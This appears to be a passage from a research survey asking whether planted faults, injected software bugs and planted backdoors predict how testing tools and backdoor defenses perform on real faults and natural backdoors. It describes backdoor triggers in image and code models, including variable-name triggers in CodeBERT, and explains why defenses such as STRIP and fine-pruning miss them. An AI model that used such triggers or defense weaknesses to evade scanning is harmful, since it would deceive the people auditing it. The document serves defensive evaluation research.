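Google has shown mutants to its programmers since 2014. When a programmer submits a change for review, the system plants mutants in the changed lines and displays some of those that the existing tests miss. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues analyzed almost 15 million of these mutants, from 662,584 changes, in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021). The more often programmers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it, and the smaller the share of new mutants that the tests missed. Testing did not increase in this way for files where programmers saw only code coverage. However, projects chose whether to use the system rather than being assigned at random, and teams that care about testing were perhaps more likely to choose it. Catching more of the new mutants also doesn't establish that the tests caught more real faults.

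To study real faults, the team used a separate set of 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's programmers had recently fixed. They generated almost 400,000 mutants in the lines affected by the fixes. They counted a bug as coupled if at least one mutant passed the tests that existed before the fix but failed the tests that came with it. Of the bugs, 1,043 (about 70%) were coupled. Existing tests already ran these lines, so a tool that only reported code coverage would not have flagged a problem.

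The result is close to the 73% that Just and colleagues found, although Google's bugs came from four programming languages and a very different organization. Petrović and colleagues also examined a random 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs, and found no obvious kind of mutation that would have helped with 23 of them. If the sample is typical, mutation cannot help with about 14% of all the bugs, compared with about 18% in the Java study. They explain that mutation can help check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one.

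The study suggests that if programmers had seen these mutants when they introduced the bugs, they might have written tests that exposed the bugs. The team did not measure how many bugs programmers actually avoided. For this analysis, they had to generate every possible mutant of each line, while the everyday system generates one per line. They argue that this difference matters little because tests usually catch either all the mutants of a line or none of them.

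### Which mutants come closest to real faults

Both of these coupling figures require only one suitable mutant per fault. Gay and Salahirad used a stricter measure and compared 31 kinds of mutation. They planted a total of 32,002 mutants for 144 of the Defects4J faults, in the lines developers had changed to repair each fault. They called a mutant a strong substitute if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault, and for the same reasons, such as the same error message.

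About 10% of the mutants met this standard, and 74 of the 144 faults (51%) had at least one such mutant. The drop from 73% to 51% comes at least partly from the stricter definition, so a coupling rate means little without the study's definition of coupling. The 10% figure also depends on knowledge that a tester normally lacks, because the researchers planted mutants only where they knew the real fault had been. This may be one reason the figure is so much higher than the 1% reported by Papadakis and colleagues.

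Some kinds of mutation came much closer to real faults than others, but the top three rankings are unreliable. The best-scoring kind, which replaces one method for setting a value with another, produced only two mutants, both for the same fault. The second-best, which replaces one shortcut assignment with another (such as `+=` with `/=`), produced 18, all in a library of mathematical functions, where such slips are probably more common than elsewhere. The third-best produced only three mutants.

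There is more evidence for two other kinds of mutant. One reverses or otherwise alters a logical condition (329 mutants), and the other makes a function return a different variable or the result of a different method (3,706 mutants). The typical mutant of either kind made some of the same tests fail as the real fault did, and for the same reasons. Mutants that change ordinary arithmetic, a standard choice in mutation tools, had no predictable relation to the real faults.

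Gay and Salahirad suggest that testers could drop the kinds of mutation that have been poor substitutes for real faults. In their data, a moderate threshold would have removed 81% of the mutants. But they chose the threshold and measured the saving on the same 144 faults, so it is unclear whether the remaining kinds would also do best on faults from other programs.

### Does the best technique on mutants win on real faults?

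Most of these studies compare sets of tests to see which is better. Researchers more often use planted faults to compare techniques, as they do with planted backdoors. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, checked whether such a comparison gives the same result on real faults. They studied eight techniques for ordering a program's tests. Large projects run their tests very often, and a good order reveals a fault early.

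The usual score for an order of $n$ tests, when the program has one fault and the $k$-th test is the first to catch it, is

$$1-\frac{k}{n}+\frac{1}{2n}.$$

If the 20th of 100 tests catches the fault, the score is 0.805. The team averaged each technique's scores over all 357 Defects4J faults and over more than 35,000 mutants.

The eight techniques averaged 0.81 on mutants and 0.63 on real faults, so testing on mutants made the techniques look much better than they were. The average fell to 0.60, slightly below the figure for real faults, after removing mutants that were trivial to catch and redundant mutants, which any test that caught some other mutant would also catch.

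The eight techniques ranked differently on mutants than on real faults. The technique that did best on mutants repeatedly picks the test that runs the most code not yet run by earlier tests. It scored 0.90 on mutants but only 0.58 on real faults, where it came last. The best technique on real faults looks for tests whose names and comments suggest different topics. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.143, which means that 16 of the 28 pairs of techniques were in the same order on both and 12 were in the opposite order, compared with an average of 14 each by chance.

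Removing the easy and redundant mutants made the average score nearly right but did not improve the ranking of techniques. Mutants and real faults gave the same order for only 13 of the 28 pairs of techniques. Scores on mutants were still 8 points too high for the technique that came last on real faults, and were now 9 points too low for the best one. These errors were in opposite directions, so they largely cancelled out in the average.

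The techniques scored close together on real faults, which limits what the study shows about whether mutants can rank techniques. Scores ran from 0.58 to 0.70, and a follow-up test found no statistically significant difference between any two techniques. The real ranking might change with another few hundred faults, and no benchmark can predict the order of near-ties. The study gives strong reason to distrust small leads on mutants, but weaker reason to distrust large ones.

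Agreement was much better with a score that also takes running time into account. Mutants then put 22 of the 28 pairs of techniques in the same order as real faults did, and the same techniques came first and last on both. However, a technique that puts slow tests first scores worse whatever the fault is, so part of the agreement probably comes from running time and is not evidence that mutants resemble real faults.

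The agreement also varied from program to program, and coupling did not explain the variation. In the original Java study, Lang, a library of general-purpose functions, had the largest share of coupled faults, at 54 of 65. Yet when Luo and colleagues calculated rank correlations for coupled faults alone, Lang's was about −0.07, so results on mutants did not show which technique was better. Closure had a somewhat smaller share of coupled faults, but its correlation was about 0.71. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of Closure's bugs are errors in conditions, which mutation tools imitate well, while Lang's repairs more often involve changes such as adding code to handle errors. The two studies used different mutation tools, which may account for some of the mismatch. But even when a fault has a suitable mutant, the mutants as a whole can have a different mix of difficulties and locations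 from the real faults, and the ranking depends on that mix.

### The four claims, for software

All of these studies count a fault as real only if somebody eventually found it. The Java collection also excludes faults that no available test could reproduce, and the Google collection contains only bugs that programmers considered urgent and then fixed. Neither includes faults that stayed hidden, and nobody knows whether mutants resemble those as closely as they resemble discovered faults.

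Success rates on mutants do not reliably carry over to real faults. Detection rates on the two were almost equal for Space, but results on mutants overstated the performance of the prioritization techniques by 18 points. Filtering out easy mutants nearly closed that gap on average, but the researchers could confirm this only because they also had the real faults. Without real faults, a tester cannot tell whether the results on mutants are accurate or inflated.

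The ranking claim is also poorly supported, though this judgment rests mainly on one study of techniques that performed about equally well. Mutants might still show which of two techniques is better when the difference is large. This would be more likely if the program's real faults were of the kinds that mutation tools imitate, as the compiler's faults seem to have been.

The improvement claim has the best support. Tests that caught a real fault usually caught additional mutants too, and test sets with the highest mutation scores found more faults even at equal size. In two very different collections, about 70% of the bugs had a mutant that could have led a programmer to the right test. These findings support the direction of the change but give little indication of its size. For roughly one fault in six or seven, working through mutants doesn't particularly help.

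None of the studies tested the screening claim directly, and the closest evidence is unfavorable. In the Java study, 118 of the 480 bug-exposing tests caught a real fault without catching any additional mutants. A tester who kept only the tests that raise the mutation score would have discarded all 118, and Just and colleagues warn that trimming a set of tests this way can make it miss real faults even when its mutation score stays the same. Screening whole sets of tests is probably safer than screening single tests, since a set that misses many easy mutants is unlikely to do well on harder faults. That argument fails when the planted faults are as hard as those in the Siemens programs, because a set of tests could miss most of them and still catch the faults programmers actually make.

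## Studies of injected security bugs and of artificially faulted neural networks

Security researchers plant bugs that have no effect until one particular value appears in the input. This makes them more like backdoors, which stay inactive until triggered, than ordinary mutants, which often misbehave on everyday inputs. Researchers who test machine-learning software plant faults in neural networks by tampering with the training or editing the trained weights, the same two methods used to plant backdoors. Neither group was studying backdoors, so any conclusion about backdoor defenses drawn from their results is an inference by analogy.

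### A bug with a trigger

Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A typical fuzzer starts with a few valid files and alters them at random. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input runs, and go on altering the inputs that reached new code. Comparing fuzzers requires programs with known bugs, which are slow to collect. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016), in *LAVA*, mention an earlier team that took about six months to document 14 of them. Their own tool, LAVA, can inject a new bug into a small program in about 15 seconds. (Brendan Dolan-Gavitt also co-wrote *BadNets*, the paper with the yellow square.)

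LAVA runs the program on a real file and tracks where each byte goes. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, so that changing them does not alter the program's course. It then picks a later function call and adds code that makes the call write to the wrong place in memory, but only if four of those bytes have one exact value. In the paper's example, the original line copies some data to the address `d`:

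```
memcpy(d, s, n+c);
```

LAVA changes it to this:

```
memcpy(d + (b==0x6c617661)*b, s, n+c);
```

Here `b` holds four little-used bytes of the input, and `0x6c617661` is the character code for the letters "lava". If `b` matches this code, the address shifts by about 1.8 billion bytes and the program almost certainly crashes. For any other value, the comparison gives 0 and the line works as before. The dishonest employee's free ticket for 73-year-olds was also triggered by one specific value, but a tester who tried every age would soon reach 73, whereas four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values.

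How hard such a bug is to find depends on details unrelated to what it does. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues point out that the injected code could compare the four bytes one at a time. A fuzzer that records which code it reaches would then detect each correct byte, and would need at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries on those bytes instead of billions.

They also varied how many values would set off a bug. They ran a fuzzer for five hours on each of 69 bugs in `file`, a program that identifies file types. The fuzzer found none of the 12 bugs that required one exact value, but 11 of the 14 that accepted any of about two million values. A second tool, which works out inputs by solving equations taken from the program's code, found 1 of the 12 and 3 of the 14. The fuzzer's lead over the second tool came almost entirely from bugs that many different values could set off.

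### Injected and organic bugs in the same programs

LAVA supplied most of the bugs for Rode0day, a monthly bug-finding competition that began in May 2018. According to Andrew Fasano, one of the organizers, the first year's contests used more than 50 programs containing thousands of injected bugs and evaluated 35 bug finders. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) examined whether success at finding injected bugs predicts success at finding organic bugs, the ones programmers make by accident.

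They ran eight fuzzers on 16 programs from the competition and 4 from LAVA-M, an older collection of LAVA bugs. Single runs lasted from one day to four weeks, and the whole study used 83.5 years of processor time. In the competition programs, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 injected bugs. Of the 150 they missed, 96 were in a single program, whose bugs were injected by a method that does not check whether any input can trigger them.

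Three of the programs (a database, a network-traffic analyzer and `file`) also contained at least 50 publicly reported organic bugs. In these three, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 injected bugs and none of the organic ones.

That zero exaggerates the difference, because Bundt and colleagues set up their experiment to suit the injected bugs, and that setup hid many of the organic ones. Most of the organic bugs corrupt memory without an immediate crash. Testers normally switch on AddressSanitizer, a detector that turns such errors into crashes, but the team left it off because LAVA bugs crash without it. Another 17 bugs, all in the traffic analyzer, require command-line options that the experiment never used, so no fuzzer could have found them there. In a later experiment by others, improved versions of two fuzzers occasionally found three of the four organic bugs in `file`.

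The organic bugs were also those that remained after earlier testing. Google had fuzzed `file` continuously for years, and its programmers had presumably fixed whatever was easy to find. The comparison is therefore unfair as a test of whether injected bugs resemble organic bugs in general, but reasonable for someone interested in the bugs that remain after years of testing.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026), a better-matched comparison, also found planted bugs easier to detect than real ones, though the gap was smaller. Twelve language models reviewed hardware designs that contained either a mutant or a real bug, here meaning an error that a language model had made while writing the design. The reviewers missed 9 of 504 mutants and 28 of 504 real bugs on the same designs. Their detection rates differed by only about four percentage points (98% and 94%), but they missed three times as many real bugs.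 For a low-risk model that passes a backdoor scan, the remaining risk is roughly proportional to the scan's miss rate. If scans also missed real backdoors three times as often as planted ones, that risk would be roughly triple the estimate from planted backdoors.

### Why the injected bugs were within reach

Bundt and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the bugs' locations. They defined a program's main path as the steps between pieces of code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Of the 204 injected bugs, 172 were at most one step away from it. In `file`, all the injected bugs were that close, while the two organic bugs they examined lay at least two functions away. In the database, a third of the code that runs when known inputs trigger its organic bugs was never reached by any fuzzer. Distance matters greatly because the computing time needed to reach new code seems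 to grow exponentially, so doubling that time may bring a fuzzer only slightly closer to a remote bug.

Injected bugs lie near the main path because LAVA has to put each one where a known input already goes. Otherwise it could not guarantee an input that triggers the bug. The method without this guarantee planted 97 bugs in an image decoder, and the fuzzers found one. Nobody can tell whether the other 96 are very hard to trigger or impossible to trigger. TrojAI admitted only backdoors with reliable triggers, which may likewise have favored backdoors that are easy to find, though the fuzzing results cannot establish this.

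Later versions of LAVA made the triggers more complicated. Instead of one exact value, a bug might require three values from the input to satisfy an equation such as

$$xy - z = C,$$

where $C$ is a constant. Several fuzzers got around this by setting $x$ and $y$ to zero, which leaves a condition on $z$ alone. The change did slow some tools down. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found one of these bugs only in week-long runs, after about three days, while another fuzzer, Angora, typically needed 100 seconds. Overall, the typical time to find a bug rose from about one minute in the easier LAVA-M programs to four minutes in the easier competition programs and three hours in the harder ones. Even three hours is well within a normal fuzzing budget, so the more elaborate bugs were still much easier than the organic ones.

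LAVA also usually stores the value that triggers a bug as a constant in the code it adds. A tester can extract all the constants from a program and give them to the fuzzer as a list of values to try. AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs without such a list and 655 with one. Bundt and colleagues warn that unrealistic bugs let developers "optimize for the benchmark", and this 44-fold gain shows how large the effect can be. When LAVA was new, NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder* reported that many popular tools found only 2% of its bugs. Tools found far more of them a few years later, but much of that gain came from techniques that suit this type of bug, so it overstates how much the tools improved at finding bugs in general.

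This weakens the improvement claim, which had the best support in the studies of ordinary mutants. A list of constants raises a fuzzer's score on injected bugs by exploiting something the injection put there, and it helps with an organic bug only if the program happens to contain the right value. A backdoor defense could likewise score better on planted backdoors by learning to recognize traces of one team's training recipe. Bundt and colleagues still recommend improving injected bugs rather than abandoning them, since they take little effort to produce and can help identify a particular fuzzer's strengths and weaknesses.

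### Putting real bugs back

In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) put old bugs back into seven widely used programs instead of inventing new ones. They used bug reports to find the changes that had fixed each bug, then undid those changes in the current version. This gave them 118 real bugs. At each one they added code that records whether an input reached the faulty line and whether it met the conditions for the fault. One bug in the encryption software OpenSSL took 10 seconds to reach and up to 20 hours, on average, to trigger. In day-long runs, seven fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43.

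One of the bugs is a natural counterpart to LAVA's. The image library libpng divides by a number it calculates from an image's width. For a certain kind of color image, that number is three times the width plus one. A width of 1,431,655,765 makes it exactly $2^{32}$, which wraps around to zero, so the program divides by zero. Essentially one exact value triggers the bug, as with a LAVA bug, but that value is not stored anywhere in the program, so a list of the program's constants would not contain it.

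Hazimeh and colleagues ran the same seven fuzzers on LAVA-M, so their rankings on injected and real bugs can be compared. On the injected bugs, AFL++ and honggfuzz, which had features for matching exact values, found 936 and 825, while none of the other five found more than 5. On Magma's real bugs, AFL++ did about as well as plain AFL in most programs. Honggfuzz again ranked near the top, as did MOPT-AFL, which had found only 3 LAVA-M bugs but was the most successful fuzzer in Magma's week-long runs.

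A tester who had screened fuzzers with LAVA-M would have rejected MOPT-AFL. LAVA-M's bugs are easy only for fuzzers that can match exact values, and many real bugs don't require that. Planted backdoors could mislead a tester in the same way if removing them required a special technique that natural backdoors don't. Magma offers a safer screen, a set of 17 real bugs that all seven fuzzers found consistently within a day. Hazimeh and colleagues suggest that if a new fuzzer misses these bugs, its developers should reconsider its strategy.

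Magma has its own bias, because it includes only bugs that somebody found. Bundt and colleagues note that known bugs can favor small improvements on the methods that discovered them. Only 54 of Magma's original 118 bugs came with an input that proves they can be triggered. When a bug report didn't include such an input, the Magma team ran fuzzers to look for one. Hazimeh and colleagues acknowledge that this may skew the collection toward bugs that fuzzers can find, but argue that new proofs from later users will keep it balanced. New proofs from fuzzing would still leave out bugs that no fuzzer can trigger. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) reports some bugs that only static analysis, which examines code without running it, could find.

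Real bugs can also stop working when the program around them changes. *In the Magma chamber* (2025) tried to revive 32 of Magma's bugs in newer versions of the programs, using an input known to trigger each one. Undoing the original fix revived 17, undoing later changes as well revived another 9, and neither worked for the remaining 6. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Magma's maintainers updated the collection, 57 of its 138 bugs no longer fitted the current code. A bug that no input can trigger counts as a miss for every fuzzer, so it lowers every fuzzer's score without changing their ranking.

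A backdoor benchmark modeled on Magma would need a supply of natural backdoors. If researchers collected them by running trigger inversion on downloaded models, the collection would contain only backdoors that trigger inversion can find, so it would overstate the performance of any defense based on the same idea.

### Faults planted in neural networks

All of the fuzzing studies concern ordinary programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) made what they believe is the first comparison of neural-network mutants with real faults. From four public collections, they kept the 86 faults that they could reproduce, that did not simply cause a crash, and that came with test data. Of these, 67 were errors in the training program, such as an unsuitable activation function (the formula a neuron applies to its input) or a badly chosen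 learning rate. The other 19 were faults in the training data, including duplicates, missing values and inconsistent entries.

For each fault, they trained a corrected network and made two kinds of mutants from it. The tool DeepCrime makes pre-training mutants by changing the training program or the data, for example by relabeling some examples, and then training the network again. DeepMutation++ makes post-training mutants by editing the trained network, for example by adding noise to the weights, silencing neurons or removing a layer. Earlier studies found editing roughly 60 to 150 times faster, because it doesn't require retraining.

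Two training runs with the same settings rarely give identical networks, so an input may expose a fault in one run and not in another. Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained each version five times. An input detects a mutant in a given run if the corrected network classifies it correctly and the mutant does not. The share of runs in which this happens is the input's detection probability, $M_t$ for the mutant and $F_t$ for the real fault. They then calculated two measures over all the test inputs $t$:

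$$\text{Coupling strength}=\frac{\sum_t \min(M_t,F_t)}{\sum_t M_t}$$

$$\text{Overlap}=\frac{\sum_t \min(M_t,F_t)}{\sum_t \max(M_t,F_t)}$$

Coupling strength is, roughly, the share of the mutant's failures that the real fault also produces. Overlap, which the paper calls intersection over union, also counts what the mutant leaves out. Suppose there are four test inputs:

| Test input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller of the two | Larger of the two |
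|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Coupling strength is 0.6/1.0, or 0.60, and overlap is 0.6/3.0, or 0.20. The mutant seems a fair substitute for the real fault by coupling strength, but it is a poor one by overlap because it works normally on C and D, the two inputs on which the real fault always causes an error.

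Coupling strength also depends on how severe the real fault is. If a fault made the network fail on every input in every run, every mutant would score 1, whether or not it resembled the fault, because all the mutant's failures would be among the fault's. A high value is therefore weak evidence of realism unless the overlap is also high.

### Which planted faults came closest

Pre-training mutants had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults, and the highest median overlap for 64. For each remaining fault, one of the two post-training settings that Ahmed and colleagues tried scored highest. They awarded ties to the pre-training mutants, which may have inflated the count of 56. For seven faults, both measures were close to zero, mostly because the networks made no errors that could distinguish the versions. But a statistical test on the size of the differences, which does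 not depend on how ties are awarded, also clearly favored pre-training mutants.

The best kinds of pre-training mutant reached a median coupling strength of about 0.60. These included changing the batch size, the number of examples the network processes before each weight update. Silencing neurons was the best kind of weight editing, at about 0.50, close to the weakest pre-training kinds. Overlap was low throughout, at about 0.15 to 0.25 for pre-training mutants and below 0.20 for edited ones. The best kinds also differed between the two measures. Removing the validation data, which developers use to monitor training, was among the best for coupling but only average for overlap.

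These figures are close to those in the table, where the fault causes 2.6 times as many failures as the mutant. Medians from different faults don't combine exactly, but the pattern suggests that the typical mutant did less damage than the typical real fault. Both tools select for milder mutants, since DeepCrime discards mutants that are too easy to detect and DeepMutation++ discards edits that damage the network too much.

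The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. DeepCrime bases its changes on studies of real faults, while many of DeepMutation++'s changes have no obvious counterpart in developers' mistakes. Some of the advantage of mutants made before training may therefore come from better-chosen faults rather than from retraining. A fairer test would make the same structural change to two copies of a network, one before training and the other after.

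### From faulty networks to backdoors

People can plant backdoors through training or by editing weights. Natural backdoors come from training, so Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that trained-in backdoors are the better substitutes for them. If the threat is an adversary who edits weights, backdoors made that way may be more realistic, and a benchmark without them would not cover that threat.

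This is a fairly long inference. The 86 faults generally made networks worse at their ordinary task, while a well-made backdoor barely affects it. On ordinary test inputs, almost every detection probability for a backdoor would be near zero, so the two measures would mostly compare noise. On triggered inputs, the measures would depend on whether the two backdoors shared a trigger.

Coupling between backdoors would have to be measured over defenses instead of inputs, by counting how many of the defenses that remove a planted backdoor also remove the natural one. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure anything like this. Two faults that cause errors on the same photographs might still respond differently to pruning or fine-tuning, and the same defense might remove two backdoors with entirely different triggers.

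Their results on data faults are perhaps the most relevant to natural backdoors, which Tao and colleagues attribute mainly to the composition of the training data. Both kinds of mutants imitated data faults less well than faults in training programs. Their overlap with data faults was always below 0.4, even though several of DeepCrime's changes relabel examples, delete them or add noise to the data. If backdoors behave similarly, poisoning a training set will not by itself make a planted backdoor resemble one that arose from the quirks of real data.

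## Tests of defenses on backdoors that nobody planted

Some researchers have tested defenses on natural backdoors directly, so their results don't depend on an analogy with software. Nobody has a record of where natural backdoors are, so the researchers first had to search for them, and their results depend partly on how they searched.

### A search guided by known attacks

In the largest search, which found the word "tomatoes" in a film-review classifier, Tao and colleagues reported in 2022 that 56 models downloaded from the internet contained 315 natural backdoors. In the 2024 conference version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues reported the same 315 in 54 models (40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers), with at least one in every model.

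The team started from 20 published attacks that plant backdoors, and worked out how each one changes an input. Some stamp a patch on an image, some blend in a second picture, and some apply a photo filter. For each kind of change, they searched the downloaded models for a version that would push many different inputs to one chosen label. For images, the search minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(g_\theta(x)),\,y_t\big)\big]+\lambda R_\theta .$$

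Here $f$ is the model, $g_\theta$ is the change with adjustable settings $\theta$, and $y_t$ is the target label. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives that label. The penalty $R_\theta$ rises steeply as the change approaches a size limit, to keep the image recognizable to people, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. A trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger it was modeled on.

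One of the classifiers came from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used software library. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made it give the target label for 94% of 50,000 test images. The planted patch the team used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. On 20 classifiers of small photographs, the best natural patches worked on 88% of images on average.

Three existing scanners, built to find planted backdoors, found far fewer than the 315 found by the new search. Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion scanner, found 24, ABS found 53 and Pixel found 65, and all of these were patches. Pixel therefore found about a fifth as many as the new search, but this fraction is not a measure of sensitivity, because the total of 315 depends on how many labels and kinds of change the team tried and leaves out any backdoors their search missed.

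The search missed some natural backdoors. When the team made small changes to an image's frequencies, which none of the 20 attacks does, they found triggers that worked on 89% of images on average in the 20 classifiers of small photographs. The 315 are therefore the natural backdoors that resemble planted ones. This bias probably helped the scanners, since a natural backdoor that resembles no known attack should be even harder for them to find.

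One of the 20 attacks, WaNet, slightly warps the lines in an image. Its natural counterparts worked on only 31.5% of images, and Tao and colleagues concluded that this kind of backdoor does not occur naturally. A defense's score against WaNet is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against natural backdoors, even if it predicts performance against an attacker who uses WaNet.

### Filters and removal methods

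Tao and colleagues also tried defenses that filter inputs or change the model. They tested STRIP, the filter that blends other images into an input, on two kinds of natural patches. For patches that work on images of any class, STRIP let through fewer than 20% of the patched images in only 4 of 20 models. For patches designed to turn one particular class into another, it did so in only one model. Tao and colleagues explain that a planted trigger is usually foreign to the training data and overrides whatever STRIP blends in, while a natural trigger uses features that the model learned from ordinary images, which mix with those of the blended-in images.

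Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate and then retrains the model a little, had almost no effect on natural patches. Two other removal methods, ANP and NAD, gave similar results. Tao and colleagues say this is because the methods are designed to remove abnormal behavior while preserving what the model learned from its normal data, which includes natural backdoors.

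Some of fine-pruning's failure may be due to how it was tested. Researchers pruned each model and then searched it again for new triggers, whereas a planted benchmark checks only whether the original trigger still works. If evaluators searched again after removing a yellow-square backdoor, they might well find a natural patch that works, even though the benchmark would record complete success. The poor results on natural backdoors are therefore not directly comparable with published scores on planted ones.

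Model hardening did better. It generates triggers during training and teaches the model to answer correctly despite them. Tao and colleagues hardened one classifier of small photographs in two ways, with patches or with style changes, then measured the ASR for six kinds of natural backdoor.

| Kind of trigger | Before | Hardened with patches | Hardened with styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 95% | 27% | 82% |
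| Patch that varies with the image | 75% | 11% | 53% |
| Generated pattern for each image | 21% | 10% | 13% |
| Half of another image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Photo filter | 48% | 36% | 0% |
| Sunrise style | 90% | 73% | 36% |

Hardening with patches helped against most other triggers that change a limited number of pixels, but helped much less against changes of style. Hardening with styles had the opposite pattern. Accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points. The pattern is some evidence that success against one kind of backdoor carries over to similar kinds, as coupling would predict, but it comes from a single model.

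### One training method, two very different results

In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) tested one defense, NONE, on both planted and natural backdoors. NONE works during training rather than on a finished model. It looks for neurons that are active for nearly every input, which Wang and colleagues regard as a sign of a backdoor. It then discards training images that affect those neurons unusually, resets the neurons, and continues training.

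On planted backdoors, the average ASR was 93.34% after ordinary training and 1.91% with NONE. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 54.83-fold reduction, although dividing one average by the other gives about 49. On natural backdoors, the reduction was 1.75-fold. They tested four combinations of data and network, averaged over triggers covering 2% to 12% of the image. They also tested two settings of DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. The ASR on natural backdoors was as follows:

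| Data and network | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, setting 1 | DP-SGD, setting 2 | NONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 87.6% | 98.9% | 87.2% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 71.9% | 61.1% | 63.6% | 37.5% |
| TrojAI, VGG11 | 72.1% | 88.8% | 88.6% | 56.7% |
| TrojAI, ResNet18 | 54.3% | 61.8% | 58.9% | 35.0% |

NONE lowered the average ASR of natural backdoors from about 71% to 41%. The first fraction in the fidelity formula, which measures the drop in ASR, is about 0.98 for planted backdoors and 0.43 for natural ones. Someone who relied on the planted result would expect an ASR near 2% and be wrong by almost 40 percentage points. This is strong evidence against the level claim, at least for this defense.

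Trigger size probably doesn't explain the difference. In a separate test on small photographs, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors with square triggers of several sizes. NONE still reduced the ASR to about 5% when the trigger covered 8% of the image, and failed only when the trigger was much larger.

A more likely explanation is that NONE relies on traces that planting leaves. It identified poisoned training images with at least 98% precision and recall in the tests that measured this, and deleting those images removes the source of the backdoor. A natural backdoor has no poisoned images to delete. The theory behind NONE also assumes that the trigger always works and that the model has no other triggers. Planted backdoors nearly meet these assumptions, but the natural triggers here worked about 71% of the time.

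The study gives mixed results on the improvement claim. NONE was better than ordinary training on both kinds of backdoor. DP-SGD lowered the average ASR on planted backdoors to about 30%, but the ASR on natural backdoors was higher than after ordinary training in five of its eight tests. A developer who adopted DP-SGD because of the planted results could have made natural backdoors worse, and would also have lost much accuracy. NONE beat DP-SGD on both kinds, so the ranking carried over, but a comparison of two methods is weak evidence about rankings in general.

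### Planted backdoors with everyday triggers

*Natural Backdoor Datasets*, also from 2022, studies planted backdoors with natural triggers, which are everyday objects such as jeans, a doormat or a chain-link fence. Its results are therefore about planted backdoors rather than natural ones. In the main experiments, the models gave the attacker's label for about 68% of images that contained the trigger object.

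Four defenses mostly failed. Neural Cleanse identified the right target label in 16% of the models. The other three are designed to detect the poisoned images. Activation Clustering, which groups images by how the network responds to them, found 9.7%. Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual patterns in those responses, found 65.0%, and STRIP found 4.0%.

Spectral Signatures found 65% of the poisoned images, but deleting the images it flagged and retraining the models lowered the backdoor's success rate by only 4% on average. About a fifth of the training images in the researchers' usual setup were poisoned, so finding 65% of those would still leave about 7 poisoned images for every 100 in the original set. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 0.5% of the images was enough for a success rate of 100%, though with a much simpler trigger. The share of poisoned images that a defense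 finds can therefore be a very misleading measure of how much of the backdoor it removes.

These failures suggest that a trigger's appearance affects how well defenses work even when the backdoor is planted. Jeans vary in size, color and position from one photograph to the next, while Neural Cleanse searches for one small, consistent pattern. A benchmark with everyday objects as triggers is therefore a harder test than one with colored squares.

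### Variable names as triggers in code models

All of these experiments used image or text classifiers from 2022 or earlier. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) extended the question to language models that read and write code. They searched for natural triggers in 44 combinations of model, task and target. They limited the search to the names of variables and functions, which a programmer can usually change without affecting what the code does.

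One of Chen and colleagues' models, CodeBERT, classifies code by whether it contains a security flaw. It correctly classified one example as defective, but the classification changed when they renamed `device_id` to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`. In a search task, they took a snippet with a secret key written into it and renamed `path` to `filename`, a change a programmer could easily make by accident. The insecure snippet rose from sixth place to second for the query "Read credentials from file".

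Natural backdoors were common in the code models, but their triggers were generally weaker than planted ones. In flaw detection, two planting methods reached an ASR close to 100%, while natural triggers ranged from 3% to 74% depending on the model and label. For models that write summaries or repair code, most natural triggers worked less than 10% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also compared how planted and natural triggers change a model's internal activity. In CodeBERT's deeper layers, inputs with planted triggers formed clear clusters, separate from ordinary inputs. By the last layer, planted triggers had shifted the internal activity by 7.8 units on average, and natural ones by 2.8. A defense that looks for a separate cluster therefore has a much smaller shift to detect when the trigger is natural.

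Existing defenses gave inconsistent results. With Activation Clustering, the ASR in flaw detection fell from 68% to 29% for one model but rose from 6% to 12% for another. With DeCE, a training method meant to stop models from overfitting to triggers, CodeBERT's ASR rose from 38% to 47%. Some of these changes may be noise, because the defenses involve retraining the model and results vary between training runs.

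Unlearning, which retrains the model to break the link between a trigger and its target label, was by far the best method. In flaw detection, it lowered the ASR from 38% to 2% for CodeBERT and from 68% to 1% for UniXcoder, with no loss of accuracy. But unlearning requires a known trigger, and Chen and colleagues used the same kind of search to find both the triggers to unlearn and the triggers for testing. They warn that an attacker who finds a different trigger could still succeed almost as often as before.

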